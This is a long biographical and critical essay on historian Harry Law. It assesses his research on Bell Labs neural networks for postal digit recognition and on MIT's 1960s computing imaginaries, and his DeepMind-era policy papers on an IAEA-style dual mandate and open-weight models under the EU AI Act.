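# Harry Law: Historian of Artificial Intelligence and Former Google DeepMind Researcher

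## Doctoral research on the history of AI at Cambridge

Harry Law is a historian of science who studies the history of artificial intelligence (AI), especially the American laboratories where researchers tried to get computers to interpret images. He began doctoral research at the University of Cambridge, worked on ethics and policy at Google DeepMind, and is now a researcher at the Cosmos Institute, which funds and trains technologists who want AI to serve human flourishing. He also writes a newsletter, *Learning From Examples*.

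Few of the dates are firm. *The coming AI ‘culture war’* (2023), a column Law published on 28 May, lists him in the byline as a researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge centre for the study of AI. His first academic articles also came out in 2023. Upcarta's *Talking AI Regulation with Harry Law* (2024), a podcast listing dated 3 January, places him at both Cambridge and Google DeepMind. By about November 2025 he was telling newsletter readers that he spent most of his time on research at the Cosmos Institute. That date is an estimate from a June 2026 copy of Reletter's directory entry *Learning From Examples*, which shows the post as seven months old. In August 2026 his author page at the magazine Works in Progress, *Harry Law*, listed him as the institute's principal researcher.

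### University records

Almost all public information about Law's doctorate comes from one short profile. The University of Cambridge lists him as a PhD student in its Department of History and Philosophy of Science and a member of Fitzwilliam College, supervised by Richard Staley. Although his name is common, there is little risk of confusing him with someone else, because the department lists his thesis, role at DeepMind, newsletter and papers on a single page.

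His thesis is about Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, and the history of "complex information processing" and AI in the late-twentieth-century United States. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, preferred "complex information processing" to "artificial intelligence" as a name for their own work. The subtitle of historian Jonnie Penn's 2020 Cambridge dissertation, *Inventing Intelligence*, names the same two subjects in the mid-twentieth-century United States. Penn examined how ideas of efficiency and authority ran through computer science, AI and management science, according to the University of Cambridge's *Dr Jonnie Penn*. Law's topic appears to continue this history a few decades later in a corporate laboratory, though it is unclear whether he and Staley planned it that way.

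Staley came to the subject from the history of physics. He wrote his 1992 Cambridge thesis on Max Born and the German physics community. Historians had been meeting to discuss AI for some years at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where Law held a postgraduate fellowship. The centre lists two Cambridge events on successive days in November 2018, one of them on the "origin myths" of AI, and a follow-up at Columbia University in May 2019. It does not name Law among the people involved.

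The department does not give a start date for Law's doctorate or list any earlier degrees. The Cosmos Institute's *Research & Fellowships* lists Law first in its research team, with only a name and an affiliation.

It is also unclear whether he has finished the PhD. He is not on the department's list of theses, the University of Cambridge's *PhD Theses*, but the list stops in 2022, when he may well have been in the middle of his research. It also lacks Penn's 2020 dissertation, so it may be incomplete even for the years it covers.

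The department's profile of Law is out of date. A copy from June 2026 still described him as a researcher at Google DeepMind, in exactly the words the University of Cambridge had used in November 2025. However, the investment firm Form Ventures introduced him as "previously a senior researcher" there in an undated interview, *Why "philosopher builders" are crucial in the AI era*, and his newsletter's description of him, as copied in Newsletterly's *Learning From Examples*, reads "former Google DeepMind researcher". These sources are more reliable because one is an interview with Law and the other is his newsletter's own account of him. The latest datable item on the department's profile is a podcast from January 2024, so the department may not have updated the page since around then. The profile's description of Law as a "PhD candidate" is no more reliable, since it appears in the same sentence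 as the DeepMind post. Reletter's author line still listed Law at both Cambridge and the Cosmos Institute in June 2026, which may reflect a continuing tie or may also be out of date.

### What a historian of science asks about AI

Suppose a computer program reads handwritten numerals. An engineer wants to know its error rate, the share of test examples it classifies wrongly, and how to lower it. A historian of science wants to know who collected the numerals and who decided which ones counted as fair samples. The historian also asks who paid for the work, what they hoped to do with it, and why anyone described the program in the language of brains. Some of these questions matter to the engineer too, because the error rate depends on the choice of test examples.

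*Science in the Age of AI* (2023), a historical review for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, is a good example of the approach. The United States had two digital electronic computers in operation in 1950, 243 in 1955, 5,400 in 1960 and 75,000 in 1970. To explain this growth, the review looks at the customers rather than at improvements in hardware. Most early buyers were industrial firms, which hoped that computers would help with scheduling, optimisation and their relations with labour unions. The review also quotes the historian Devin Kennedy, who traces the basic questions of theoretical computer science to mid-century efforts to manage capital. That is a much bigger claim, because buyers' motives explain why the machines sold but don't on their own show what shaped the theory.

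Historians began studying AI relatively late. The early accounts were mostly by practitioners looking back on their own field, and by anthropologists and sociologists such as Lucy Suchman, Diana Forsythe and Harry Collins, who observed AI researchers at work and doubted their idea of intelligence. The researchers wanted to reduce intelligence to formal rules or data processing, while their observers held that knowledge is social and bodily, and depends on experiences that computers would always lack. Historians' questions do not depend on whether that prediction comes true; for example, a historian can ask who labelled the training data even if the system works very well.

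### Neural networks, connectionism and symbolic AI

Law's research deals with artificial neural networks, which went in and out of fashion. A neural network is a program made of connected numerical units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, using examples, until the outputs are mostly right.

Take the handwritten numeral again. A scanner turns it into a grid of brightness values, say 16 by 16, which makes 256 numbers. Each unit in the network takes in some numbers *x*, multiplies each by the strength *w* of the connection it arrives on, adds up the results with a constant *b*, and puts the total through a simple function *f*:

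*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

The result *y* goes on to the next layer of units. The last layer has ten, one for each digit, and the unit with the highest value is the network's answer. At first the strengths are random and the answers are worthless. So the training procedure compares the ten outputs with the correct label, computes a single measure of the error, *E*, and works out how *E* would change if each strength were slightly larger. Then it moves every strength a small step, of size η, in the direction that makes the error smaller:

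*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*E*/∂*w*

It repeats this for thousands of images, without a programmer ever writing down what a 7 looks like. Back-propagation is the method of computing all those slopes efficiently, working backwards from the output layer.

Connectionism is an approach to AI that builds systems that learn from data through networks of simple units. Its traditional rival, symbolic AI, represents knowledge as symbols and manipulates them by explicit rules. A symbolic program for reading numerals might contain the rule that a closed loop above a straight stroke is a 9. Anyone can read that rule and dispute it, but it fails on a hurried 9 whose loop doesn't quite close, and the programmer has to write another rule. Expert systems, which stored specialists' knowledge as long lists of "if–then" statements, brought the rule-based method to business and medicine.

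The introduction by Ali, Dick and colleagues to *Histories of artificial intelligence*, a 2023 collection that Staley co-edited, dates symbolic programs to the 1950s to 1970s, expert systems to the 1960s to 1980s, and data-driven machine learning, which includes neural networks, from the 1940s to the present. The Royal Society's review gives slightly different years for the first two but also dates connectionism from the 1940s. Both chronologies make the learning approach older than the term "artificial intelligence", which dates from 1955, although a common version of the history puts symbolic AI first and neural networks later. The Royal Society's review treats "AI" as a suitcase word, meaning that people have used it for different techniques in different decades.

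Penn goes further and regards the opposition between the two camps as a construct. He wants historians to concentrate on what they share, which is the use of mathematical formalism to claim thinking as a matter for computing. The two do look alike at that level of abstraction. But a rule that somebody wrote is different from a connection strength that nobody wrote, and the difference affects what researchers can say about why their system gave a particular answer. A historian of Bell Labs in the 1980s and 1990s can hardly do without this distinction.

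### The Sawyer Seminar and its volume

The collection grew out of a research seminar, "Histories of Artificial Intelligence: A Genealogy of Power". The Mellon Foundation, an American philanthropy, funded it under its Sawyer Seminar programme, and Staley organised it with Penn, Syed Mustafa Ali, Stephanie Dick, Sarah Dillon and Matthew Jones. The seminar's website, the University of Cambridge's *Histories of Artificial Intelligence*, lists reading groups on Alan Turing and learning machines, on scientific management and on data colonialism, and a training session on the history of connectionism. After twelve months, the seminar held a meeting at Homerton College on 14 and 15 December 2021. According to the University of Cambridge's *Winter Symposium*, four of the sessions were for contributors to a planned journal issue to discuss their papers. Law is not among the fourteen holders of fellowships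 and awards on the website, and his documented links to the project are his supervisor and the journal issue.

Four themes ran through the seminar:

- Hidden labour is the human work behind systems that pass for automatic, such as labelling data, moderating content and mining minerals.
- Encoded behaviour concerns the way such systems discipline the people who use them.
- Disingenuous rhetoric is the gap between how people describe or sell a system and what it does.
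- Cognitive injustice is the charge that AI's definitions of intelligence narrow what counts as knowledge, to the cost of marginalised groups in particular.

The issue appeared in 2023 as volume 8 of *BJHS Themes*, a journal of the British Society for the History of Science, with an introduction and fourteen articles. In the introduction, Ali and colleagues reject the usual accounts in which AI begins with Turing in 1950 or at a Dartmouth College workshop in the summer of 1956. They propose a "genealogy" in the sense of the French philosopher Michel Foucault, which traces many tangled lines of descent without arriving at a single origin. They ask why people came to group so many different technical and political systems under one name.

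Ali and colleagues' answer is management. They see AI as a late stage of a "Management Age" that began in the 1500s, when the verb "manage" entered English, rather than as a liberating product of an "Information Age" that began in the 1950s, as people describe it. In their view, symbolic programs, expert systems and neural networks have little in common technically but reflect the same managerial, military and industrial ways of thinking. They also argue that, across times and places, AI has helped those who already hold power to consolidate it.

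The articles support some parts of this argument better than others. They strongly support the claim that "AI" is a historical label rather than a natural kind, and the Soviet material is the best evidence for it. Olessia Kirtchik writes about Dmitry Pospelov, a former general who from the 1970s redefined AI in the Soviet Union as a way of controlling complex systems that are hard to describe exactly, with machines as "tools to think with". Much of what Soviet researchers called AI in those years was called human–computer interaction in the United States, where it became a different discipline with different historians.

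The claim about power is harder to assess, though some of the cases are strong. In the mid-2010s, the government of Salta province in Argentina worked with Microsoft on a system to predict which adolescents would become pregnant, and the contributors who studied it connect the project to a much older tradition of state intervention in reproduction there. The editors also report that management came up in the articles more often than they had expected, but this may not be surprising, since they had recruited contributors through a seminar with "power" in its title. A collection made that way can show that AI has often served managers and states, but not how often it has done anything else, because nobody looked for those cases.

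The editors concede that historians have no privileged standpoint and take the terms "network" and "system" from the same ideas as engineers do. One contributor, Sarah T. Hamid, applies the critique to historians of computing. The editors also state that their criticism of AI is not meant to improve it. This is slightly at odds with the career of one contributor, who by January 2024 was at a company that builds AI.

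Law's article appears in a group of four on computer vision. The others cover X-ray diagnosis, the scanning of cattle for meat and fat, and the large photographic collections that developers use to train image-recognition systems. *Bell Labs and the ‘neural’ network, 1986–1996*, which lists Cambridge as Law's only affiliation, examines how a group at AT&T trained networks to read handwritten digits and described those networks in the language of the brain. Ali and colleagues took the article as strong support for Penn's idea of *animo nullius*, or "no person's mind". Penn modelled the phrase on *terra nullius*, the legal fiction by which colonisers declared inhabited land to be empty, and uses it to describe how AI researchers have treated the mind as territory that nobody had yet claimed.

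## What his studies of Bell Labs and MIT argue

Law's Bell Labs article is twelve pages long and draws on technical papers, press interviews and company films. It begins with the financial effects of AT&T's 1982 antitrust settlement, in which the company agreed to give up its local telephone companies in return for the right to sell computers. The Washington Post put AT&T's assets at about $152 billion in 1983 and $34 billion a year later. Robert Lucky, a Bell Labs executive, later said that the break-up had ended "blue sky thinking" there. Law studies the Adaptive Systems Research Department in Holmdel, New Jersey, which dates from 1984. In his account, the department worked under pressure to produce things that AT&T could sell.

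### How the digits reached the network

The group's first test data came from twelve friends, who wrote each digit ten times in boxes. Recognition programs soon got more than 99 per cent of the test digits right. The group decided this was too easy and asked the US Postal Service for real mail, according to its own 1995 account, *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, by LeCun, Jackel and colleagues.

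The digits came from envelopes passing through the post office in Buffalo, New York. Postal Service contractors turned each image into black and white pixels, found the ZIP code and cut it into separate digits. Separating them was hard because neighbouring digits often touch and a single 5 may be in two pieces. The contractors' algorithm sometimes cut off part of a digit or picked up stray ink. A vertical fragment of a 7, for example, could end up in the data as a mislabelled 1.

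The Bell Labs researchers then removed stray marks and scaled the digits to a standard size. *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits*, by Denker, Gardner and colleagues, describes how their 1988 system also straightened slanted digits, thinned every stroke as far as possible without breaking it, and passed 49 hand-designed templates over the result to find features such as line ends and arcs. The network received only these features. When the researchers fed it the raw images instead, the error rate was at least five times higher. The network's success therefore depended heavily on work the engineers did before any learning took place.

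Law wrongly says that the 1988 system worked on raw images and that the thinning step belonged to the network Yann LeCun built next. LeCun was trying to do without hand-made features. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a version in which a 16-by-16 image goes straight into the network and training sets all the feature detectors. This matters for Law's argument because the amount of hand-built preprocessing shrank while the results improved.

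### The error rates

Law traces a fall in the error rate from 6 per cent in 1988 to 5 per cent for LeCun's first postal network and 3.4 per cent for its successor. The error rate for people was about 2.5 per cent.

The network was making about twice as many mistakes as people on handwritten digits. The 3.4 per cent error rate comes from a test on 2,007 handwritten digits and 700 printed ones, and Le Cun and colleagues report that all the mistakes were on the handwritten digits. That makes about 92 mistakes in 2,007, or 4.6 per cent. Vapnik, whose 1991 paper on learning theory is Law's source for the human figure, gives the network a higher rate, 5.1 per cent. The human figure is uncertain, because Vapnik got it privately from two colleagues and does not describe how they tested people.

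| System | Error rate with no rejections | Share rejected to reach 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| Denker and colleagues, 1988 | 6% | 14% |
| LeCun's first postal network | 5% | not given |
| Le Cun and colleagues, handwritten and printed | 3.4% | 5.7% |
| The same network, handwritten only | about 4.6% (calculated) | 9% |
| People, as reported by Vapnik | about 2.5% | not given |

Law argues that the choice of data made the networks look more capable than they were, and the printed digits would have been good evidence for this. The journal issue's editors put the point more strongly in *An introduction to the history of AI*, crediting him with showing that the researchers managed what counted as a handwriting sample and so presented error rates in their own favour.

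However, other choices made the group's figures worse. LeCun and colleagues removed the worst of the badly cut digits from the training data but deliberately left them in the test set. These "butchered" characters made up about 2 per cent of the test and limited how well any system could do. In the 1989 test, about half of the network's mistakes came from faulty cutting and another quarter from wrong labels. The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) also notes that people cannot recognise a non-negligible share of the postal digits. The group could have reported more flattering figures by continuing to use its friends' handwriting.

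### The 1993 system and its human sorters

In June 1993 Craig Nohl, a Bell Labs researcher, told the San Francisco Chronicle that the postal system could read about three-quarters of the handwritten ZIP codes it received. The rest were so sloppy that the computer left them for people to sort. Law gives no figure for how many ZIP codes the computer misread.

This sounds much worse than an error rate of 3 or 5 per cent, but it measures how often the machine is confident about all five digits of a basic ZIP code. In the laboratory, the 1989 network had to reject 9 per cent of handwritten digits to get its errors down to 1 per cent. If rejections fell at random, only 0.91⁵, or about 62 per cent, of whole codes would get through. In practice rejections cluster, because someone who writes one digit carelessly tends to write the others carelessly too, so the true share would be higher. Three-quarters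 is roughly what one would expect from the published results.

The designers had planned for rejected letters from the start. Denker and colleagues explain that an envelope sent to the wrong city costs the Postal Service far more than one the machine rejects, so they aimed to minimise the cost of the whole operation rather than the number of errors. Law cites an estimate of forty dollars per thousand letters for counting mail by hand. If sorting cost about the same, people would still have to sort the 250 rejected letters in each thousand, at a cost of ten dollars, but the machine would save up to thirty dollars, less its own cost.

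Law pairs Nohl's remark with a technical paper from the same year, but the two match less well than he implies. *Address Block Location with a Neural Net System*, by Graf and Cosatto, describes a system that finds the address on an envelope; other modules read it. The system found the address in over 98 per cent of clean images and 85 per cent of very noisy ones. Law gives the second figure as 75 per cent, which makes it seem to confirm Nohl's three-quarters.

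### Did brain language hide the work?

Law mainly argues that the language of neuroscience made the networks look like independent perceivers, and so drew attention away from the contractors, postal workers and institutions they relied on. He gives many examples of this language. The group called the brain an "organic computer" in 1987. LeCun named a technique for deleting surplus connections "optimal brain damage". A journalist at R & D Magazine wrote in 1991 that neural networks "think like you and me".

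There is less evidence that the language hid anything. Law's best example is the phrase "minimal preprocessing", which LeCun's team applied to images that contractors had already located, cleaned up and cut apart. He adds that the researchers "later" conceded that the cutting was a very difficult problem, but his footnotes cite the same page of the same article for both remarks. In their conference paper, LeCun and his colleagues also call some of the contractors' steps very hard tasks and thank the contractors, identifying them by their employer. An engineer who read these papers would have known about the contractors' work.

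A newspaper reader might not have, and Law's argument is stronger here. Robert Ford, a Bell Labs publicist, said in 1992 that the research would free people from drudgery, while the system was creating a new kind of drudgery for the people who handled its rejects. The technical papers are sometimes evasive too. Denker and colleagues write that when the machine fails, the Post Office may find the destination "by other means", without saying that these were employees. But Nohl told a large newspaper exactly who did the rest of the sorting, and Law himself quotes him. Law also takes a researcher's phrase about incorporating "contextual analysis" as a euphemism for clerical workers, but this example is weak because the phrase could just as well refer to software that checks a doubtful character against its neighbours.

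Some of the brain language was also more than decoration. Law quotes a remark that some of the network's filters were remarkably similar to feature detectors in biological vision. He attributes it to Denker's 1988 paper, but his footnote cites LeCun's 1989 paper. Engineers had designed the detectors in Denker's system by hand with biology in mind, so a resemblance would have been unsurprising. But in LeCun's system the detectors came from training, which made the resemblance a finding that another researcher could check, though it fell far short of showing that the network worked like a brain.

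The hidden labour counts against calling the postal system autonomous and against giving the network all the credit in 1988, when recognition depended heavily on hand-built features. But the 1989 network correctly identified about 95 in 100 single digits that had been cut out and scaled, whoever did the cutting. Law mostly writes about how people portrayed the systems, and his evidence supports his claims about that portrayal better than it would support a claim that the recognition was fake.

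### Digits as proxies

Law takes the idea of a proxy from the media historian Dylan Mulvin. In LSE's *Q&A with Dylan Mulvin on Proxies* (2021), Mulvin describes proxies as the people, places and things that we choose to stand in for the world. People can produce knowledge with a proxy when the real thing is too large, too distant or too dangerous to use.

In *Dylan Mulvin, Proxies*, Law (2023) reviews Mulvin's book almost without reservation. He retells its main cases: a mock town in Arizona where American troops practise urban warfare, the metal cylinder near Paris that defined the kilogram for 130 years, the actors who play patients for medical students, and a cropped Playboy photograph of the model Lena Forsén, which engineers used for decades to test image-processing methods. Law takes the idea of hygiene from the kilogram. The cylinder's keepers washed it in a fifty-minute ritual before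 comparing it with its copies, and he follows Mulvin in seeing cleaning data as the same sort of work.

The idea fits the postal digits well. A few thousand handwriting samples from one post office represented all the ways Americans write numbers, and somebody had to decide which samples were suitable. Law limits himself to postal data, so he leaves out an episode that shows how much such a decision can matter. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology held a digit-recognition competition in which the training digits came from paid census workers and the test digits from uncooperative high-school students. Competitors with error rates below 1 per cent on the census workers' writing did much worse on the students', as LeCun and colleagues recount. The Bell Labs group responded by mixing the two sources to make a new benchmark, MNIST, which researchers used for decades.

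Law stretches the concept when he adds that the feature detectors stood in for organic ones and the networks for the human brain. Anyone can test whether Buffalo's digits represent other people's by collecting more digits, but there was no comparable test for the network as a stand-in for the brain, and the group was not using it to learn about brains. "Metaphor", which Law uses elsewhere in the article, would be an adequate word for this relationship.

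He is more persuasive about "atypical data". In 1989 LeCun's team displayed some oddly written digits that the network had classified correctly, although they looked quite unlike anything in its training set. Law objects that the team was using a few strange successes as evidence of general reliability. The group's later work supports him, since by 1995 two of its members had observed that this family of networks performed poorly on rare, atypical patterns.

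### MIT and the pictures of the future

Law's other 2023 paper, *Computer vision*, is about the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1960s. Its central concept is the sociotechnical imaginary, a shared picture of a future society and its technology that shapes what people fund and build. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim defined the term with national projects in mind, and Jasanoff argues that states create imaginaries to present themselves as champions of science. Law argues that scientists also created imaginaries, to win back some control from the state that was paying them.

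Sponsored research made up about 80 per cent of MIT's operating budget in the 1960s, and the federal government supplied 96 per cent of the sponsored money in 1969. If both figures held in the same year, federal research money covered about 77 per cent of the budget. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave $2 million in 1963 to start Project MAC, a computing programme. Law argues that MIT and the agencies eventually depended on each other, because the agencies came to need the expertise they had paid for.

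His best-known example is HAL 9000, the computer in the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He calls it a diegetic prototype, a fictional technology that makes a real one seem feasible. "Diegetic" means belonging to the world of the story. The characters treat HAL as ordinary equipment, so the audience sees a machine that talks, plans and reads lips as something that somebody could build. Marvin Minsky, an MIT computer scientist and a leading advocate of symbolic AI, was one of several technical advisers on the film, and he advised on what such a machine could do and which technical hurdles stood in the way. Law concludes that HAL promoted Minsky's approach, but a cinema audience probably could not have told which approach HAL used. HAL also kills members of its crew, which seems unlikely to win support for a research programme. Law replies that Minsky and the director, Stanley Kubrick, saw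 the film as a warning about managing such machines badly rather than about the machines themselves.

Law's clearer examples come from television. In 1961 MIT and the network CBS made "The Thinking Machine", in which the MIT laboratory director Jerome Wiesner predicted that computing would start a revolution and change the face of the earth. MIT also had its own programme, "MIT Science Reporter", from 1963 to 1966. Fernando Corbató appeared on it to explain time-sharing, which let many people use one computer at once from separate consoles. He told viewers that the existing method of running jobs in batches was the next big bottleneck, and that time-sharing, which he had developed himself, was the way past it. Law adds that these visions of the future were for a white middle-class audience and left out the Black researchers who worked in MIT's computing laboratories.

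This evidence shows that MIT scientists publicised futures in which their own methods mattered a great deal. In his abstract, Law goes further and describes them as "fabricating imaginaries to covertly exert influence" over research. Broadcasts and magazine articles are poor evidence for this claim about intent. Corbató may have praised time-sharing because he believed in it, because a producer asked him to, or because he wanted ARPA to hear, and the broadcast would look the same in each case. Grant proposals, private letters or the recollections of ARPA officials could help distinguish these motives, but Law relies almost entirely on what the scientists said in public. He doesn't point to a funding decision that changed as a result. The chronology also weakens his case, since Project MAC was funded five years before HAL reached the cinema.

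The more modest version of his thesis still holds. Scholars had treated imaginaries mainly as tools of government, and Law shows that scientists also produced and spread them.

### From scale to general ability

Law is also sceptical of the idea, which he finds at Bell Labs, that networks only had to keep growing to reproduce more of human thought. The group had a network that read digits and was building faster chips to run larger networks, and he argues that this presented recognition to the public as a problem of scale. In 1993 the San Francisco Chronicle forecast that the "intelligence" of chips would increase ten-thousandfold, until they began to approach the complexity of the brain. Law compares this reasoning to a habit among AI researchers, noted by the technology scholar Alison Adam, of solving a narrow problem and then making claims about problem-solving in general.

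Law also reports evidence against his own account. In 1989 John Denker, lead author on the first postal paper, criticised the "beltway bandits" (slang for Washington contractors) who were promoting neural networks as a general problem solver. Law argues that Denker indulged in brain metaphors while rejecting the conclusion they encouraged. That seems fair to Denker, but it means a leading member of the group publicly opposed that conclusion. The boldest statements in the article come from journalists.

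The researchers' own claims about scale were narrower and drew on measurements. On MNIST, LeCun and colleagues report an error rate of 1.7 per cent for a network with about 3,000 adjustable values, 1.1 per cent for one with 17,000 and 0.9 per cent for one with 60,000, which also had extra training images. Size was not the only factor, since a plainer network with about 123,000 connection strengths had an error rate of 1.6 per cent. They correctly predicted that the advantage of neural networks would become more striking as training databases grew, though their digit results could not have shown how large it would become.

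By late 2026, general-purpose AI models were proving long-standing mathematical conjectures and finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. These models are neural networks vastly larger than anything at Holmdel, though better training methods have also contributed a great deal. In his article, Law describes the belief that intelligence is "a matter of engineering" as an assumption, in a tone that suggests he doubts it, and these results count against that doubt. They also count against the claim that larger networks could not lead to general ability, though he does not quite argue that.

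Law's claim about rhetoric doesn't depend on how AI later developed. In 1993, a system that passed a quarter of handwritten ZIP codes to human sorters was very weak evidence about the future of intelligence, and it would have been just as weak if progress had stopped the next year. Minsky's forecasts at MIT can be judged in the same way. In the 1960s, he expected researchers to largely solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation, and he backed the symbolic approach. It took about two generations, and the approach that succeeded was the one he had campaigned against.

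## Ethics and policy work at Google DeepMind

By 6 September 2023, Law was an "ethics and policy researcher" at Google DeepMind, according to the author note to Law and Krier's *Open-source provisions for large models in the AI Act* (2023). The piece summarises a paper he wrote with Sébastien Krier, a policy manager at the company who later became a Cosmos Institute fellow. Neither the note nor Law's University of Cambridge profile gives a start date, a team or any tasks. Two pieces that Law published in January and May 2023 mention only Cambridge, so he may have joined DeepMind that summer, during his doctorate, though people with two affiliations often give only one. Form Ventures' phrase "senior researcher" could reflect a promotion at DeepMind or just loose wording.

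*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Iason Gabriel, Arianna Manzini and colleagues, is Law's only publication that is clearly company work. Google DeepMind holds the copyright to the book-length report, which lists Law thirty-third among its 57 authors. The author list does not specify roles, but the executive summary and introduction credit only Gabriel, Manzini and Geoff Keeling, so Law contributed to some other part.

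The report is about AI systems that take instructions in ordinary language and plan and carry out a series of actions for the user. It covers safety and misuse, the relationship between assistants and their users, and effects on society such as misinformation and lost jobs. Gabriel and colleagues argue that a good assistant cannot simply do what its user wants, because developers and the rest of society have claims too. For example, an assistant that reserves tables at five restaurants so that its user can choose later helps that user but harms the restaurants and other diners. They also point to an "evaluation gap", because most tests examine a model by itself and miss what happens when people rely on it or when millions of assistants interact.

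Law published his other work from this period under his own name in outside journals and magazines, though he wrote the two most substantial pieces with DeepMind colleagues.

### The dual mandate

Law and Lewis Ho published "Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?" in Nature Reviews Physics in 2023. A dual mandate requires one body to both spread a technology's benefits and limit its dangers. Ho works on DeepMind's AGI Strategy and Governance team, according to the OECD. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI with human-level abilities.

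The precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded by governments in 1957. An earlier American proposal, the Baruch Plan of 1946, would have given an international body a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected it. Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 works, includes one explanation, that the plan looked like an attempt to cement American dominance. In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower instead proposed giving countries help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for letting an international agency check that they did not use it for weapons. Hatz counts Law and Ho among the writers who look to this moment for lessons about AI.

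Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the IAEA's founding statute sets out both tasks. The agency must "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity". It must also ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its assistance for military purposes. The second task is weaker, since it covers only the agency's own assistance and requires only what the agency is able to do.

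The two tasks can support each other. A government that wants reactors and trained engineers has a reason to let inspectors in, and the agency learns about a country's nuclear programme by helping to build it. The agency was also able to start small. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, but it now has 178 member countries and its inspections are much more intrusive.

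But the tasks can undermine each other, because reactors and trained engineers are also useful to a weapons programme. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. An agency that promotes a technology also has a motive to find it safe, which creates a conflict of interest. In 1974, the US Congress voted to break up the country's Atomic Energy Commission, largely because critics thought one body should not both promote nuclear power and regulate it.

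Law and Ho's answer to the question in their title is closer to "in part" than to "yes". According to Hatz, they think it would be inappropriate to copy any single existing institution. One reason is that software is diffuse and changes quickly, which makes it much harder to monitor than nuclear material. Inspectors can't weigh a trained model as they can uranium, and someone can copy the file in minutes.

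Other critics are harsher. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, reject the comparison because the technologies are so different. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* gives three reasons: AI has far more uses, its strategic effects come by degrees, and nobody can reliably keep others from getting its inputs. The third is the most damaging to a dual mandate, which depends on offering countries something in return for inspections. The IAEA can do this because enriched uranium is hard to get, but an AI agency would have much less to bargain with if countries could download capable models for free.

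Belfield, a researcher at the same Cambridge centre where Law was a fellow, replies that although a finished model may be intangible, training one takes huge numbers of advanced chips. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each product on the international list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He proposes an International AI Agency with a dual mandate, and an agreement that would restore the trade by allowing only countries that meet the agency's standards to import the best chips.

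This reply is good but incomplete, because the agency would not control the chips itself. As *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out, states, not the IAEA, impose export controls. Belfield also concedes that his scheme would be much less attractive if better algorithms sharply reduced the computing power needed for training. And chip controls come too late for a model already released.

Later papers have mostly cited Law and Ho's article as a warning. Hatz cites it on the difficulty of monitoring software and the case against copying the IAEA. The dual mandate is central to Belfield's plan, but he takes it from the IAEA's statute and mentions Law and Ho only in a list of earlier discussions.

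### Open-source models and the AI Act

Law's paper with Krier is about AI models whose developers publish the weights, the connection strengths set during training. Such models are often loosely called open-source in this debate. Anyone can run or modify them, and the developers cannot take them back.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, whose rules depended on how risky a use of AI was. Later amendments added duties for "foundation models", which developers train on broad data and others adapt to many tasks. The full paper, *Open-source provisions for large models in the AI Act*, appeared in the Cambridge Journal of Science and Policy while legislators were still negotiating. The June 2023 draft also covered foundation models released under open-source licences. It defined commercial activity broadly, so a developer who gave a model away but charged for technical support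 could face the full duties.

Law and Krier thought this covered too much. They wanted regulators to leave the open models of 2023 unrestricted, partly because heavy liabilities would concentrate power in a few companies. But they expected later models to pose biological or cybersecurity risks and did not know how soon, so they wanted regulators to start building the capacity to test for specific dangerous capabilities. Law and Krier proposed restricting the release only of models "demonstrably more complex, capable, and dangerous" than existing ones. For all foundation models, they proposed more documentation and structured access, which lets outsiders use or study a model under controls without getting a copy of it. They admitted that transparency rules probably would not stop dangerous models from spreading and might sometimes make things worse.

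Their expectation about risk was right. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models provide meaningful help towards biological and chemical weapons, as well as offensive cyber capability.

The Act as adopted looks fairly similar to what Law and Krier wanted, though there is no evidence that they influenced it. It came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages until August 2027, according to *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025). Developers of ordinary open models are exempt from some transparency duties if they publish the weights and describe the architecture. They must still comply with copyright law and summarise their training data, as inno3's *Open source and AI* explains. All the rules apply to models with "systemic risk", the most powerful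 class, even if they are open, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*.

| | Law and Krier's proposal | The Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary open models | No restrictions on release, but documentation and access requirements | Exempt from some transparency duties; copyright and training-data duties remain |
| The most dangerous or powerful open models | Safety tests, and restricted release if the results are alarming | The same duties as closed models |

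The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but it is unclear how firmly the EU will enforce them. Schwab and colleagues cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who argues that the EU has repeatedly delayed implementing the Act and that enforcement against the leading developers is politically fragile. Still, among the twenty jurisdictions in their study, none home to a leading developer, only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

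Open-source advocates would object that Law and Krier's plan still favours large companies. EleutherAI, a research group that trains and publishes models, argues that open collaborations let smaller players compete with American and Chinese giants. A volunteer project could struggle to pay for safety tests, while a company selling access to a closed model could carry on as before. Law and Krier's best defence is that their restrictions apply only to models beyond anything released by 2023. Belfield's cost estimates support them, since he thinks no academic or open-source group could afford to train a frontier model. However, this defence weakens as training costs fall.

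*The Open-Weight Paradox* takes the objection further and argues that restricting access may undermine safety itself. Structured access partly answers this, because outside researchers could still check a developer's claims, but the check is not very independent if the developer chooses the researchers. On the other hand, a mistaken release is harder to correct than a mistaken restriction, because a regulator can lift a restriction but nobody can recall published weights. That seems a good reason to test the most capable models before release, though it does not settle where the threshold should be.

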